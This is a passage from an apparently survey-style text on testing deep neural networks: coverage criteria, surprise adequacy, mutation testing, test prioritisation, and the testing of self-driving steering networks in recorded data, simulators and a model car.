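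One objection is that the result depends on which layer the tester picks. With LSA on digits, the AUC for the Carlini/Wagner attack was 99.6% in an early layer and 38.0% in the last hidden layer, where the adversarial images were less surprising than ordinary ones.

The result also depends on randomness in training. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained 100 networks with the same design and data to classify digits. The AUC of LSA on adversarial images ranged from 88% to 96%, while that of DSA varied less. They recommend averaging LSA over several trained networks, which multiplies the work.

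DSA is slow on large datasets because it compares every test input with the whole training set. For MNIST, that means 600 million comparisons (10,000 test images × 60,000 training images). Weiss and colleagues cut the time on a desktop computer from 132 seconds to 4, and found that using only a third of the training images gave almost the same detection performance. But Yuan and colleagues found that DSA took more than 12 hours to assess one test suite with ImageNet's million or so training images.

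### Mutation testing

Mutation testing puts known faults into a program and counts how many the tests detect. For an ordinary program, a tool might change a plus sign to a minus sign, which creates a faulty copy called a mutant. The suite "kills" the mutant if at least one test passes on the original but fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Because a network's behaviour comes from its training, mutation testing has to put faults in the training process or the trained network. In *DeepMutation* (2018), Lei Ma and colleagues proposed operators for both. Source-level operators change the training data or the training program, for example by mislabelling or removing some of the data, and then train a new network. Model-level operators change the weights, neurons or layers of a trained network, and take less computation because they need no retraining. *What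 Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) points out that the model-level operators resemble those of MuNN, another early tool, which can also alter a trained network's weights.

Randomness in training makes it harder to decide whether the suite has detected a source-level fault. Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same program on the same data produce different networks. Suppose both classify 98.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. Each makes 150 errors, but almost certainly not the same 150, so some tests pass on one network and fail on the other. The rule for ordinary programs would then count the second network as a killed mutant, even though no fault was introduced.

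Jahangirova and Tonella therefore proposed a rule that allows for this randomness, as *DeepMetis* (2021) reports. A tester can train the original and the mutant several times each and compare the two sets of accuracies. If five original networks score between 98.3% and 98.6%, and five mutants between 98.2% and 98.5%, chance could easily explain the difference. The probability that all five mutants would score lower than all five originals by chance is 1 in 252.

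DeepCrime, a later tool, imitates mistakes that developers make, such as setting too low a learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. *DeepMutation* left open whether artificial faults resemble those people introduce, and DeepCrime partly addresses this.

The mutation score is still hard to interpret. In the experiment with 101 DeepCrime mutants described earlier, the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set killed 44. The other 57 may have survived because the test set is weak or because the changes were harmless. A network can train well with a slightly lower learning rate, for example. The score also takes a lot of computation, since training 101 mutants five times each requires 505 training runs.

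Mutation testing is nonetheless the most direct of these measures, because it checks whether a suite detects faults known to exist. It suits a developer who has a labelled test set and wants to know whether it would reveal a mistake in the data or the training program. *DeepMetis* generates new inputs to kill the mutants that a test set misses.

### Covering the features of the inputs

When developers retrain a network, they have to measure its neuron coverage again. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl proposed manifold combination coverage (MCC), which depends only on the test inputs and not on the network under test.

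MCC uses a variational autoencoder to compress each image into a short list of numbers. Ideally, each number describes a feature, such as how slanted a digit is. MCC divides the range of each number into k sections that contain equal shares of the training images. With d numbers per image, there are k^d combinations of sections, and

MCC(T) = (number of combinations that at least one x ∈ T reaches) / k^d

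In a small demonstration with two numbers, each divided into ten sections, 45 handwritten digits reached 34 of the 100 combinations. Byun and colleagues had deliberately left out all 2s and 6s. When they used the autoencoder to generate images for the empty combinations, some showed a 2 or a 6, and another showed a 0 in a style that the suite lacked. A tester can therefore see what kind of input is missing, whereas an uncovered neuron gives little idea of which test to add.

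The number of combinations grows very quickly. In their main experiments, Byun and colleagues used seven numbers with five or six sections each, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 combinations. They capped their test suites at 10,000 inputs, so coverage could not exceed 12.8% or 3.6%, respectively.

Dola and colleagues developed a similar criterion, which Kim and colleagues call input domain coverage in their 2026 critique of neural coverage. It borrows from combinatorial testing, which usually requires only combinations of a few features at a time. For example, if the features are seven numbers, each with its range divided into five sections, there are only 525 combinations of two features. Kim and colleagues report that this criterion correlates strongly with fault detection.

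These measures can only show that a suite is complete with respect to what the autoencoder has learned. If its training images include no tunnels, no combination will represent tunnels. A photograph of a tunnel will fall into an existing combination, perhaps one already covered, so the measures will not show that tunnel scenes are missing from the suite.

Importance-driven coverage shares the abbreviation IDC with input domain coverage, but it measures neuron activations. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) trace the network's output backwards and divide it among the neurons of each layer according to how much each contributed. They select the most influential neurons, group each one's activations into clusters, and measure how many combinations of clusters a suite reaches. This leaves out neurons that hardly affect the output, but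 there can again be many combinations, such as 59,049 for ten neurons with three clusters each.

### Ranking inputs by uncertainty

A company that records road scenes all day has far more images than people can label. Test prioritisation ranks the unlabelled images so that people first label those the network has probably got wrong. DeepGini does this using only the network's output. If p_c is the probability that the network assigns to class c, the score is

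G(x) = 1 − Σ_c p_c²

With three classes and probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the score is about 0.04. An image with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has a score of about 0.66, so it goes near the top of the list. The score takes almost no computation, because the network already produces the probabilities.

Such rankings can save a lot of labelling. In *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019), Byun, Sharma and colleagues ranked inputs with several scores, including uncertainty and surprise. The top 20% of the ranked inputs contained more than 80% of the failures.

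DeepGini's main weakness is that it ranks confident mistakes near the bottom. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one digit classifier with FGSM, its wrong answers had an average confidence of 97.6%. An image with that confidence gets a DeepGini score below 0.05, so a labeller with a limited budget would never see it. A ranked selection is also unsuitable for estimating accuracy, because it contains far more failures than the network would produce in use. Many of those failures may also have the same cause.

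Uncertainty may not be the best guide for choosing images to retrain on. *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) selects altered images by their loss, the error that training tries to reduce, and by how close that loss is to the highest value within a small distance of the original image. Retraining on these images improved robustness by an average of 50.65% more than retraining on images selected by DeepGini. The paper measured robustness as accuracy on adversarial examples made with FGSM or PGD. Those methods also search for high loss, so the test favoured *RobOT*. Unlike DeepGini, *RobOT* also needs the correct label of each original image.

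### Neural coverage

Yuan and colleagues returned to activations in 2021 with neural coverage (NLC), which measures a layer's neurons together. They argued that neurons in a layer jointly represent an input, so a criterion that checks each one separately misses most of what the layer does. They set out eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

1. It describes activations as continuous values, without sorting them into "on" and "off" or into sections.
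2. It takes into account how neurons vary together.
3. It describes how the activations of a layer are distributed.
4. It responds to density, meaning which activations are common and which are rare.
5. It can use information from the training data.
6. Computers can calculate it with matrix operations, which run fast on graphics processors.
7. Adding a test takes little extra computation, however many tests came before.
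8. The tester has no settings to choose.

NLC's designers judged that none of twelve older criteria fully met any of their first four requirements, and that only NLC met all eight. They wrote the requirements themselves and designed NLC to meet them, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. But the last requirement addresses a real problem, because neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage and surprise coverage all depend on settings that the literature gives testers little help in choosing.

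NLC is based on covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. For neurons i and j with activations o_i and o_j, averaged (E) over the tests,

cov(i, j) = E[(o_i − E[o_i]) · (o_j − E[o_j])]

The covariance is positive if the two activations tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall when the other rises. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which shows how widely its activations spread. NLC adds up the absolute values for all pairs in a layer, divides by the square of the number of neurons m_l, and sums over the layers l:

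NLC(T) = Σ_l (1/m_l²) · Σ_i Σ_j |cov(i, j)|

If Pei and colleagues' "nose" and "red" neurons form a layer of two, with activations of (1, 0) for a face and (0, 1) for a red car, each neuron has a variance of 0.25 and their covariance is −0.25. The absolute values of the four entries in the covariance matrix add up to 1, and dividing by 2² gives an NLC of 0.25.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether more varied test suites score higher on the criteria. They added random noise to 100 test images to make suites of 10,000 and 100,000 near-copies, then compared these with the ordinary test set of 10,000 different images. The table shows how much each suite increased coverage beyond that of the training data, for a ResNet-50 network and CIFAR-10 photographs.

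| Criterion | 10,000 different images | 10,000 noisy copies | 100,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 2.15 points | 2.52 points | 4.54 points |
| k-multisection coverage (k = 100) | 8.52 points | 26.96 points | 28.37 points |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0 points | 1.75 points | 4.85 points |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 146 sections | 307 sections | 426 sections |
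| Neural coverage (NLC) | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

Only NLC ranked the different images first. The other measures gave higher scores to the noisy copies even when the suites were the same size, probably because noise produces unusual activations. This failing is serious but may depend on the kind of copy. In Ren and colleagues' experiments on language models, boundary coverage correctly scored 5,000 different texts above 5,000 slight variations on a few.

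NLC also guided a fuzzer well. For the same network, the NLC-guided fuzzer saved 10,000 images, of which the network misclassified 8,716. An unguided fuzzer also saved 10,000 images, of which the network misclassified 4,730. With neuron coverage as the guide, the fuzzer saved only 1,817 images, of which the network misclassified 1,063. The comparison with the unguided fuzzer was not quite even, because a guided fuzzer could try up to 50 mutations before it saved one, while the unguided fuzzer always saved its first attempt.

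### When adding tests lowers the score

Kim and colleagues published a detailed critique of NLC in 2026. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had introduced a rival measure, surprise adequacy, but readers can check the critique's central objection with simple arithmetic.

Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. Their average is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The larger suite contains every test in the smaller one, so it tests at least as much, but its score is lower.

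Yuan and colleagues had anticipated this, so NLC updates its score only when the score would rise. In the example, NLC would ignore +5 and −5 and stay at 100. But if those two tests came first, the score would start at 25 and rise to 62.5 once the other two were added. The same four tests can therefore score 100 or 62.5, depending on their order.

To measure how much this matters for real networks, Kim and colleagues shuffled test sets 20 times and recalculated NLC. The lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest for ImageNet and up to 4.22% below it for CIFAR-10, so a developer comparing two suites should ignore small differences. The effect is much too small to explain the result with the noisy copies, because the different images scored about 20 times as high as the same number of copies.

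The rule can also discard tests that NLC should reward. In the example of the face and the red car, adding the clown, with activations of (1, 1), lowers both variances to 0.22 and shrinks the covariance to −0.11. NLC falls from 0.25 to 0.17, so the rule would discard the clown, although no earlier test had activated both neurons. TensorFuzz would have kept it, using its distance measure.

Kim and colleagues also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total NLC score in every network they tested, because activations vary much more there. In practice, NLC is therefore close to a measure of one layer. They suggest reporting a separate score for each layer, although two suites may then each score higher in some layers, so that neither is better overall.

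Adding up absolute covariances also loses information. Kim and colleagues give an example of two layers with the same total. In one, the first neuron varies with the second and the second with the third, while in the other, only the first and third vary together. Kim and colleagues propose using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which corresponds to the volume the activations fill. The determinant is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second.

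For a single neuron, the determinant equals the variance, so it also falls from 100 to 62.5 in their example, and they acknowledge that it would not solve the basic problems. The determinant is zero if any neuron in the layer has the same activation for every test, or if the layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests. Both conditions are common in large networks.

### What a coverage criterion must satisfy

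Kim and colleagues argue that a coverage criterion should have three properties that testers of ordinary software take for granted. Writing f(T) for the score of suite T:

- **It never falls when tests are added.** If suite Y contains all the tests in suite X, then f(X) ≤ f(Y).
- **It does not depend on the order of the tests.** The score is a property of the suite as a whole.
- **It has a known maximum.** Otherwise the tester cannot express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop.

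Criteria that count covered items always have the first two properties, because adding a test cannot make a covered item uncovered and the order of counting does not change the total. The table shows whether each measure in this section, as well as TensorFuzz's corpus size, has each of the three properties.

| Measure | Never falls | Independent of order | Known maximum | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
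| Surprise coverage | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the tester sets U | Checking for a mix of familiar and unusual inputs |
| Mutation score, with a statistical test | No | Yes | Yes, but harmless mutants may put it out of reach | Checking whether a labelled suite notices mistakes in development |
| Input-domain coverage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Finding missing kinds of input |
| TensorFuzz's corpus size | Yes | No | No | Guiding a fuzzer |
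| NLC, counting only increases | Yes | No | No | Guiding a fuzzer |
| NLC, recalculated for the whole suite | No | Yes | No | Comparing the variety of suites |

Adding tests can lower the mutation score, because if accuracy on the new tests varies a lot from one training run to the next, they may hide a difference that was significant before. The number of inputs TensorFuzz keeps depends on the order in which it sees them, because it keeps an input only if its activations are far enough from those of the inputs already kept. For example, if three inputs have activations of 0, 1 and 2 and the minimum distance is 1.5, TensorFuzz keeps two of them if it sees 0 first, but only one if it sees 1 first.

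These properties conflict with what Yuan and colleagues wanted. To get a percentage, a tester normally has to divide the activations into regions and set an outer limit, so the measure is no longer continuous or free of settings. A measure can have the first two properties without such choices. For instance, the distance between a neuron's lowest and highest activations is 20 for +10 and −10, and stays at 20 when +5 and −5 are added. But this distance has no maximum unless the tester sets one, perhaps from the training data, and it doesn't reflect gaps inside the range.

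A fuzzer doesn't need a coverage measure with a maximum, because it only has to determine whether a new input is worth keeping. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can be useful for fuzzing, and they call Yuan and colleagues' fuzzing experiment properly designed. A developer who has to justify ending the tests needs a measure with a maximum, and reaching that maximum has to be meaningful. Neuron coverage has all three properties, yet DeepXplore brought it to 100% in the counted layers of the steering networks with 12 seeds.

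### Comparisons on the same inputs

Byun and colleagues compared several of these measures on nine networks. They used independently collected images instead of adversarial examples and, for digits and photographs, also used images with realistic corruptions. They drew inputs in random order from a large pool and kept up to 10,000 that raised a given coverage score. They also selected inputs by uncertainty alone. The table gives results for the three ResNet-32 networks. Balance measures how closely the mix of labels matches that of the training data, with 1 for a perfect match.

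| How they chose the tests | Digits: failures | Digits: balance | CIFAR-10: failures | CIFAR-10: balance | Steering: failures | Steering: balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.0% | 0.98 | 11.2% | 0.99 | 17.1% | 0.64 |
| MCC (k = 6) | 7.6% | 0.98 | 11.6% | 0.98 | 40.0% | 0.77 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 26.6% | 0.98 | 17.8% | 0.97 | not applicable | not applicable |
| k-multisection coverage (k = 20) | 7.7% | 0.98 | 10.1% | 0.97 | 25.1% | 0.69 |
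| Uncertainty | 40.9% | 0.98 | 43.3% | 0.90 | 55.7% | 0.69 |

Selecting images by uncertainty exposed by far the most failures, and combining uncertainty with any coverage criterion exposed fewer for all nine networks. A developer whose only aim is to find failures among unlabelled images therefore has little reason to measure coverage. The drawback is that selecting by uncertainty made the mix of classes less balanced, as the CIFAR-10 column shows.

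Surprise coverage did better than random selection on both classification tasks, which is some of the better evidence for a coverage criterion on non-adversarial inputs. It may have done better because it requires a suite to include inputs from every section of the range of surprise values. Few images are very surprising, so such a suite will contain an unusually large share of them.

MCC was no better than random selection at finding failures in digits and photographs. It was much better for steering, where the test images came from different drives than the training images, and it also improved the balance there. This suggests that covering input features is most useful when the test data differ from the training data, although one steering dataset is not enough to establish that.

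The choice of measure mattered least for retraining. The CIFAR-10 network in the table reached 95.9% to 97.0% accuracy whichever method selected the additional images.

Studies are harder to compare because researchers use different datasets, networks and definitions of success. Guo and colleagues call for standard benchmarks in their 2025 survey, and Kim and colleagues note that there is not yet a comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks. Until there is, Kim and colleagues recommend testing coverage criteria on deliberately introduced faults, using a series of suites in which each contains all the tests of the one before. Researchers could then measure how strongly a criterion responds as a suite improves, without having to decide in advance which of two unrelated suites is more diverse.

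## How have these methods been used on self-driving cars?

Researchers have added rain, fog and snow to road images and found thousands of altered images that change a steering network's output. Most of these experiments used recorded images and a few public networks. When other researchers had such networks steer a simulated or toy-sized car, a network's average error on recorded images was often a poor predictor of whether the car stayed on the road.

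### Why steering networks?

Some of the worst failures on the road happen in conditions that developers have few recordings of. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) lists a fatal Tesla crash, reported in July 2016, in which the camera did not recognise a white truck against a bright sky. Recording every such condition would take a great deal of driving. A car can label its camera images automatically by logging the driver's steering angle with each frame, but only for the roads and weather the driver meets. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* that the Udacity test set contains only sunny scenes.

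Since a car can drive safely at slightly different angles, the oracle also has to tolerate small differences and still catch large ones.

Metamorphic testing provides such an oracle. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output may change when the input changes in a known way. For a program that calculates sines, sin(−x) must equal −sin(x), so a tester can check the program without knowing the correct value of either. For a self-driving car, rain should hardly change the steering angle on a given bend.

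### DeepTest's search for new images

DeepTest alters road images in nine ways. It can change the brightness or contrast, or shift, enlarge, shear or rotate the image to imitate a different camera position. It can also blur the image or add fog or rain, which Tian and colleagues made with Photoshop filters.

There are too many combinations to try them all, so DeepTest uses a greedy search that keeps whatever raises neuron coverage:

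1. Take an image from the stack, which at first contains only the seeds.
2. Apply two transformations, each with a random strength. Choose them at random, unless an earlier transformation of this image raised coverage, in which case use that one again as the first of the pair.
3. If the new image raises coverage, save it as a test, add it to the stack and remember its two transformations.
4. Otherwise, count a failed try. After a set number of failures, go on to the next image.
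5. Stop when the stack is empty.

Tian and colleagues tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, the networks that had placed second, third and sixth in the Udacity competition. Rambo combines three smaller networks. Chauffeur has one part that extracts features from each image and another that predicts the steering angle from the last 100 images. The table shows neuron coverage for 100 seed images, for 7,000 altered versions of them (seven transformations at ten strengths each), and for the greedy search. A neuron counts as covered if its rescaled output exceeds 0.2.

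| Network | Seeds | 7,000 altered images | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur (image part) | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, first part | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo, second part | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, third part | 97% | 97% | 98% |

The search raised coverage efficiently, needing only 221 to 864 images per network. It is less clear whether the search also finds errors efficiently, because Tian and colleagues did not compare it with an unguided search on equal terms.

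DeepTest justifies using neuron coverage by arguing that it correlates with the steering angle, so images with different coverage should make the car behave differently. The correlation was strong for the Epoch model (0.78) but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. With thousands of images, even correlations this weak are statistically significant, but they help little in choosing tests. A correlation with the steering angle also does not show that coverage helps find images the network gets wrong.

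### How much may the angle change?

The strictest relation would require the same angle before and after the change, which would raise a false alarm for every harmless difference. DeepTest instead accepts the angle for an altered image if

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human driver's angle for the original image i, and θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the altered version. MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and the tester chooses λ. A larger λ means fewer false alarms but more missed errors.

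This check compares the network's output with the human driver's rather than with the network's own earlier output, so it needs labelled seeds, even though Tian and colleagues call it a metamorphic relation. Its tolerance also grows with the network's ordinary error. A less accurate network is therefore allowed larger deviations, which makes the error counts unsuitable for ranking networks.

The size of the tolerance in degrees is unclear. The networks' outputs run from −1 to 1, representing steering angles from −25° to 25°. Tian and colleagues give Chauffeur's mean squared error as 0.06, so with λ = 5 the permitted error would be √0.3, or about 13.7°. But Ul Haq and colleagues list Udacity's published figure for Chauffeur, 0.058, as the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the mean squared error. If DeepTest's 0.06 is that figure rounded, and the calculation used its square,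 the permitted error was about 3.4°.

Some alterations change the correct steering angle. Rotating an image by 30°, for instance, makes the road appear to run in another direction. For simple transformations, DeepTest therefore counts errors only if the transformation, at a given strength, keeps the network's mean squared error within ε of its original value. This removes many false alarms, but it can also hide real weaknesses. If a network steers badly on almost every blurred image, its average error rises and DeepTest excludes the errors on those images.

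With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors. The last column shows how many Tian and colleagues judged to be false alarms when they looked through the images.

| Alteration | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 | 27 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 23 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 34 |
| Greedy search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 46 |

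Nearly two-thirds of the errors come from the Rambo model on foggy images. These errors may well have a single cause, since Rambo works from the differences between consecutive images and fog reduces contrast. The error count is higher for the greedy search than for the simple transformations, but the two rows are not comparable because the researchers applied the filter only to the simple transformations.

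The total number of errors depends heavily on the tolerance. With ε unchanged, it is 39,690 for λ = 1 and 3,464 for λ = 10. False alarms make up only 2% of the 6,339 errors, though Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their check was subjective. They also judged from a still image whether the steering was safe, as Pei and colleagues had done with DeepXplore's guard-rail example.

Retraining Epoch on images with added fog and rain reduced its error on other such images from 0.18 to 0.10 for fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 for rain. The researchers randomly chose 66% of the images for retraining and used the other 34% for testing. Because the images are frames of a video, many test images must have been almost identical to ones in the retraining set, so a recording of a different road would have been a better test.

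### DeepRoad's generated snow and rain

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected in *DeepRoad* that DeepTest's weather looks artificial. Its fog resembles smoke laid over a darkened picture, and its rain is a set of lines, whereas real rain also wets the lens and blurs the view. If a network fails on such an image, the cause may be the unrealistic image rather than a flaw in the network. Simple filters also cannot produce snow, because it changes the road and the trees in different ways.

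DeepRoad uses an image generator called UNIT, which learns from two unpaired sets of images, such as sunny roads and snowy roads. UNIT combines variational autoencoders with GANs to turn a sunny image into a snowy one. It also learns to recover the original image after making it snowy and converting it back, which makes it less likely to move the road.

The researchers took 1,000 frames from one YouTube video of heavy snow and 1,000 from another of hard rain. They then converted the Udacity recordings and compared each network's answer for the original frame with its answer for the converted one. DeepRoad counts an inconsistency if

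|DNN(x) − DNN(τ(x))| > ε

where τ is the change of weather and ε is the tolerance in degrees. This needs no labels. The recordings contain 20,826 frames in total.

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's results are suspicious. In rain, all 5,279 differences of more than 10° were also more than 40°. If steering runs from −25° to 25°, as in DeepTest, Autumn's steering must have swung from nearly full lock on one side to nearly the opposite lock every time. Autumn bases its steering on a calculation of how things have moved between frames. DeepRoad converts each frame separately, so details may flicker from one to the next and make that calculation wrong. The count may therefore reflect a flaw in the generated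 video more than Autumn's response to rain.

Zhang and colleagues judged the realism of the images only by eye, so readers cannot tell how many were flawed. Automated checks like those described earlier would not be enough to determine the number, but a survey of human judges could have given an estimate.

Rwightman was the most consistent network, although Autumn and Chauffeur had ranked above it in the competition. Consistency is worth measuring separately from accuracy but can't replace it, because a network that always steered straight ahead would have no inconsistencies. The relation also suits steering better than other driving tasks such as braking, because snow doesn't change the shape of a bend but does mean that a car should brake earlier.

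### Does neuron coverage help a network detect people?

Many driving systems use neural networks to recognise what is around the car and leave the steering to other software. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, tested whether coverage helps improve such a network. They used YOLOv3, which draws a box around each person it finds, and CrowdHuman, a collection of photographs of crowds.

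They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), which rises when the network finds more of the people and draws fewer false boxes. An altered image counted as a bug if

mAP(altered) / mAP(original) ≤ α

with α set to 0.6 or 0.3. In a stricter version, the altered image also had to have higher coverage than the original. The coverage measures were neuron coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, and the last two together. For each way of altering images, this gave eight retrained networks with a coverage requirement and two without. The table shows how much mAP improved on average, relative to the original network.

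| Images used for retraining | Tested on | With coverage | Without coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | Ordinary images | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Natural changes | Corrupted images | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Natural changes | Adversarial images | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial changes | Ordinary images | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial changes | Corrupted images | 35.9% | 36.4% |
| Adversarial changes | Adversarial images | 63.5% | 67.2% |

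The networks retrained without coverage did better in five of the six comparisons. Results varied a lot between individual networks, however. For example, the two networks retrained without coverage in the third row improved by 58.3% and 68.6%. The comparisons therefore do not show that coverage does harm, but the study gives no reason to calculate it, which agrees with the results for image classifiers.

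The gains from retraining are probably overstated. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained the original network on about 10,000 photographs and looked for bugs by altering another 5,000. For each bug they found, they added both the altered photograph and its unaltered version to the training data. The retrained networks therefore also learned from ordinary photographs that the original network had never seen, which may explain much of the 26% gain on ordinary photographs. Retraining on the same number of unaltered photographs would have shown how much of the gain came from the altered ones.

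### From one wrong angle to a crash

All these experiments are model-level tests, which run the network alone on recorded images. In a system-level test, the network controls a real or simulated vehicle, and each command affects the images the camera captures next.

A badly wrong steering angle may have little effect if it lasts for only one frame. The Udacity camera recorded 20 frames per second, so a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 centimetres between frames, and the wheels may barely move before the network's output is right again. Small errors can matter more when they repeat. A network that steers slightly too far left in every frame gradually moves the car off centre. The network then receives images from positions that a careful human driver seldom recorded, and its errors may grow.

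Ul Haq and colleagues measured how often the two kinds of test disagree. They ran three networks from the Udacity competition in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, on 90 scenarios with different roads, traffic and weather. For the model-level test, the simulator produced a sequence of images with the correct steering angles, and a network passed if its average error was below 2.5°. For the system-level test, the network steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

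| Network | Passed both | Failed only when driving | Failed only on recorded images | Failed both | Tests disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60.0% |

In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed the test on recorded images but then failed to keep the car in position. In one scenario, its error was below 1° for every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate.

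A large error on recorded images was a reliable warning, since 74 of the 76 runs that failed the model-level test also failed when driving. But 83% of all runs failed when driving, so predicting failure every time would have been right in 83% of runs, while the model-level test matched the driving result in only 44%. The networks had learned from real, sunny roads, but the scenarios included simulated snow, rain and fog. The results might have been different for networks that usually drove well.

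The results also depend on the 2.5° limit. Ul Haq and colleagues chose it as the error that would take a car one metre off centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That figure holds if the car travels the 22.5 metres it covers in that time in a straight line 2.5° off course (22.5 × sin 2.5° ≈ 0.98). But the steering angle is the angle of the front wheels relative to the car, and wheels held 2.5° off make the car follow a curve. With 2.7 metres between the axles, the car would drift about four metres. Real errors vary and partly cancel out, but the limit still looks lenient, and a stricter one would have let fewer networks pass on recorded images. The researchers report that halving the limit changes the numbers but not their conclusion.

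The researchers also looked for conditions, such as straight roads or dry weather, under which a developer could trust the test that needs fewer resources. They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours of simulation. Their best rule for predicting when the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time.

### A dispute over averages

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella argue that part of this disagreement comes from how the experiment measured error. They repeated an earlier version of the experiment from 2020 and found two problems.

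One problem is that averaging can hide a short, large error. Suppose a network drives for 60 seconds, with an error of 0.5° for the first 57 seconds and 12° for the last three, when the car leaves the road. The average error is only about 1.1°, so the network passes the model-level test despite its obvious error just before the crash. The other problem is that the simulator's autopilot supplied the reference steering angles while following its own path. Once the network has drifted from that path, it sees different images from the autopilot, so the autopilot's angles are no longer correct.

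Using a simulator and a small radio-controlled car, Stocco and colleagues compared only the last three seconds (63 images) before the car left the road. They labeled each image with the human driver's steering angle for the most similar-looking training image from the same part of the track. The two kinds of test now mostly agreed, and the errors did visibly accumulate in most of the image sequences that led to a failure.

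This explains many of the failures, but it does not mean that testing on recorded images can replace driving. The researchers could pick out the last three seconds only because they already knew when the car had left the road. A developer with only recorded images doesn't know when that would happen, and may have no images from the path the network would have taken. In practice, it is more useful to look at the largest errors over a short period than at the average over a whole drive.

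### Do simulated failures happen on a real car?

Driving simulators make system-level tests affordable, but they simplify both the images and the car. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale self-driving model car, on an 11-metre track with a simulator running a digital copy of the track. They trained three kinds of network (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) separately for each environment and checked that every trained network could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

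They then corrupted the camera images during the drive in 19 ways, such as adding noise, blur or fog and changing the brightness, each at five strengths. This gave 285 pairs of one-lap drives. They scored each failure by whether the car recovered and how early in the lap it left the track.

The score was the same in both environments for 165 pairs (58%), worse on the real car for 76 (27%) and worse in the simulator for 44 (15%). The real car left the track without recovering in 191 drives, compared with 152 in the simulator. The difference was largest for changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation. With these changes, the networks completed 18 of 45 drives without a failure in the simulator but only seven on the real car.

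Adversarial examples, by contrast, did more harm in the simulator than on the real car. The researchers added one fixed pattern to the camera images to push the car to one side. Of 36 pairs of drives, 16 were worse in the simulator and none was worse on the real car. The researchers suggest that noise in real camera images weakens the attack. A developer who tested only in the simulator would have underestimated the danger from poor images and overestimated the danger from this attack.

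In normal driving, the steering angles did not differ statistically between the two environments but the cars' paths did, so model-level results would not have shown the difference. The real car made sharper and more frequent corrections, perhaps because its motors respond with a delay.

Stocco and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the number of real drives. They measured how uncertain the network was in the simulator by running it repeatedly with random neurons switched off and recording how much its answers varied. Of the 86 drives that had succeeded in the simulator, they repeated on the real car only the half in which the network was more uncertain. This avoided 44 drives and still found 21 of the 25 failures. They report "just 5%" missed failures, which is four out of all 86 drives. Those four were among the 21 severe failures, so the method missed 19% of the severe failures.

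The experiments used one slow car on one track without traffic. They are good evidence that simulated results do not always hold in the real world, but the percentages may not apply to full-size cars.

### Simulation-based testing since 2024

Recent research has tried to widen the range of conditions simulators can show and to search them more efficiently. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, added image generators to physics-based simulators so the network under test could drive through conditions the simulator does not offer. This extends DeepRoad's idea from recorded images to system-level tests. They also measured how much computing time the generators add, which matters because the network needs a new image for every step of the drive.

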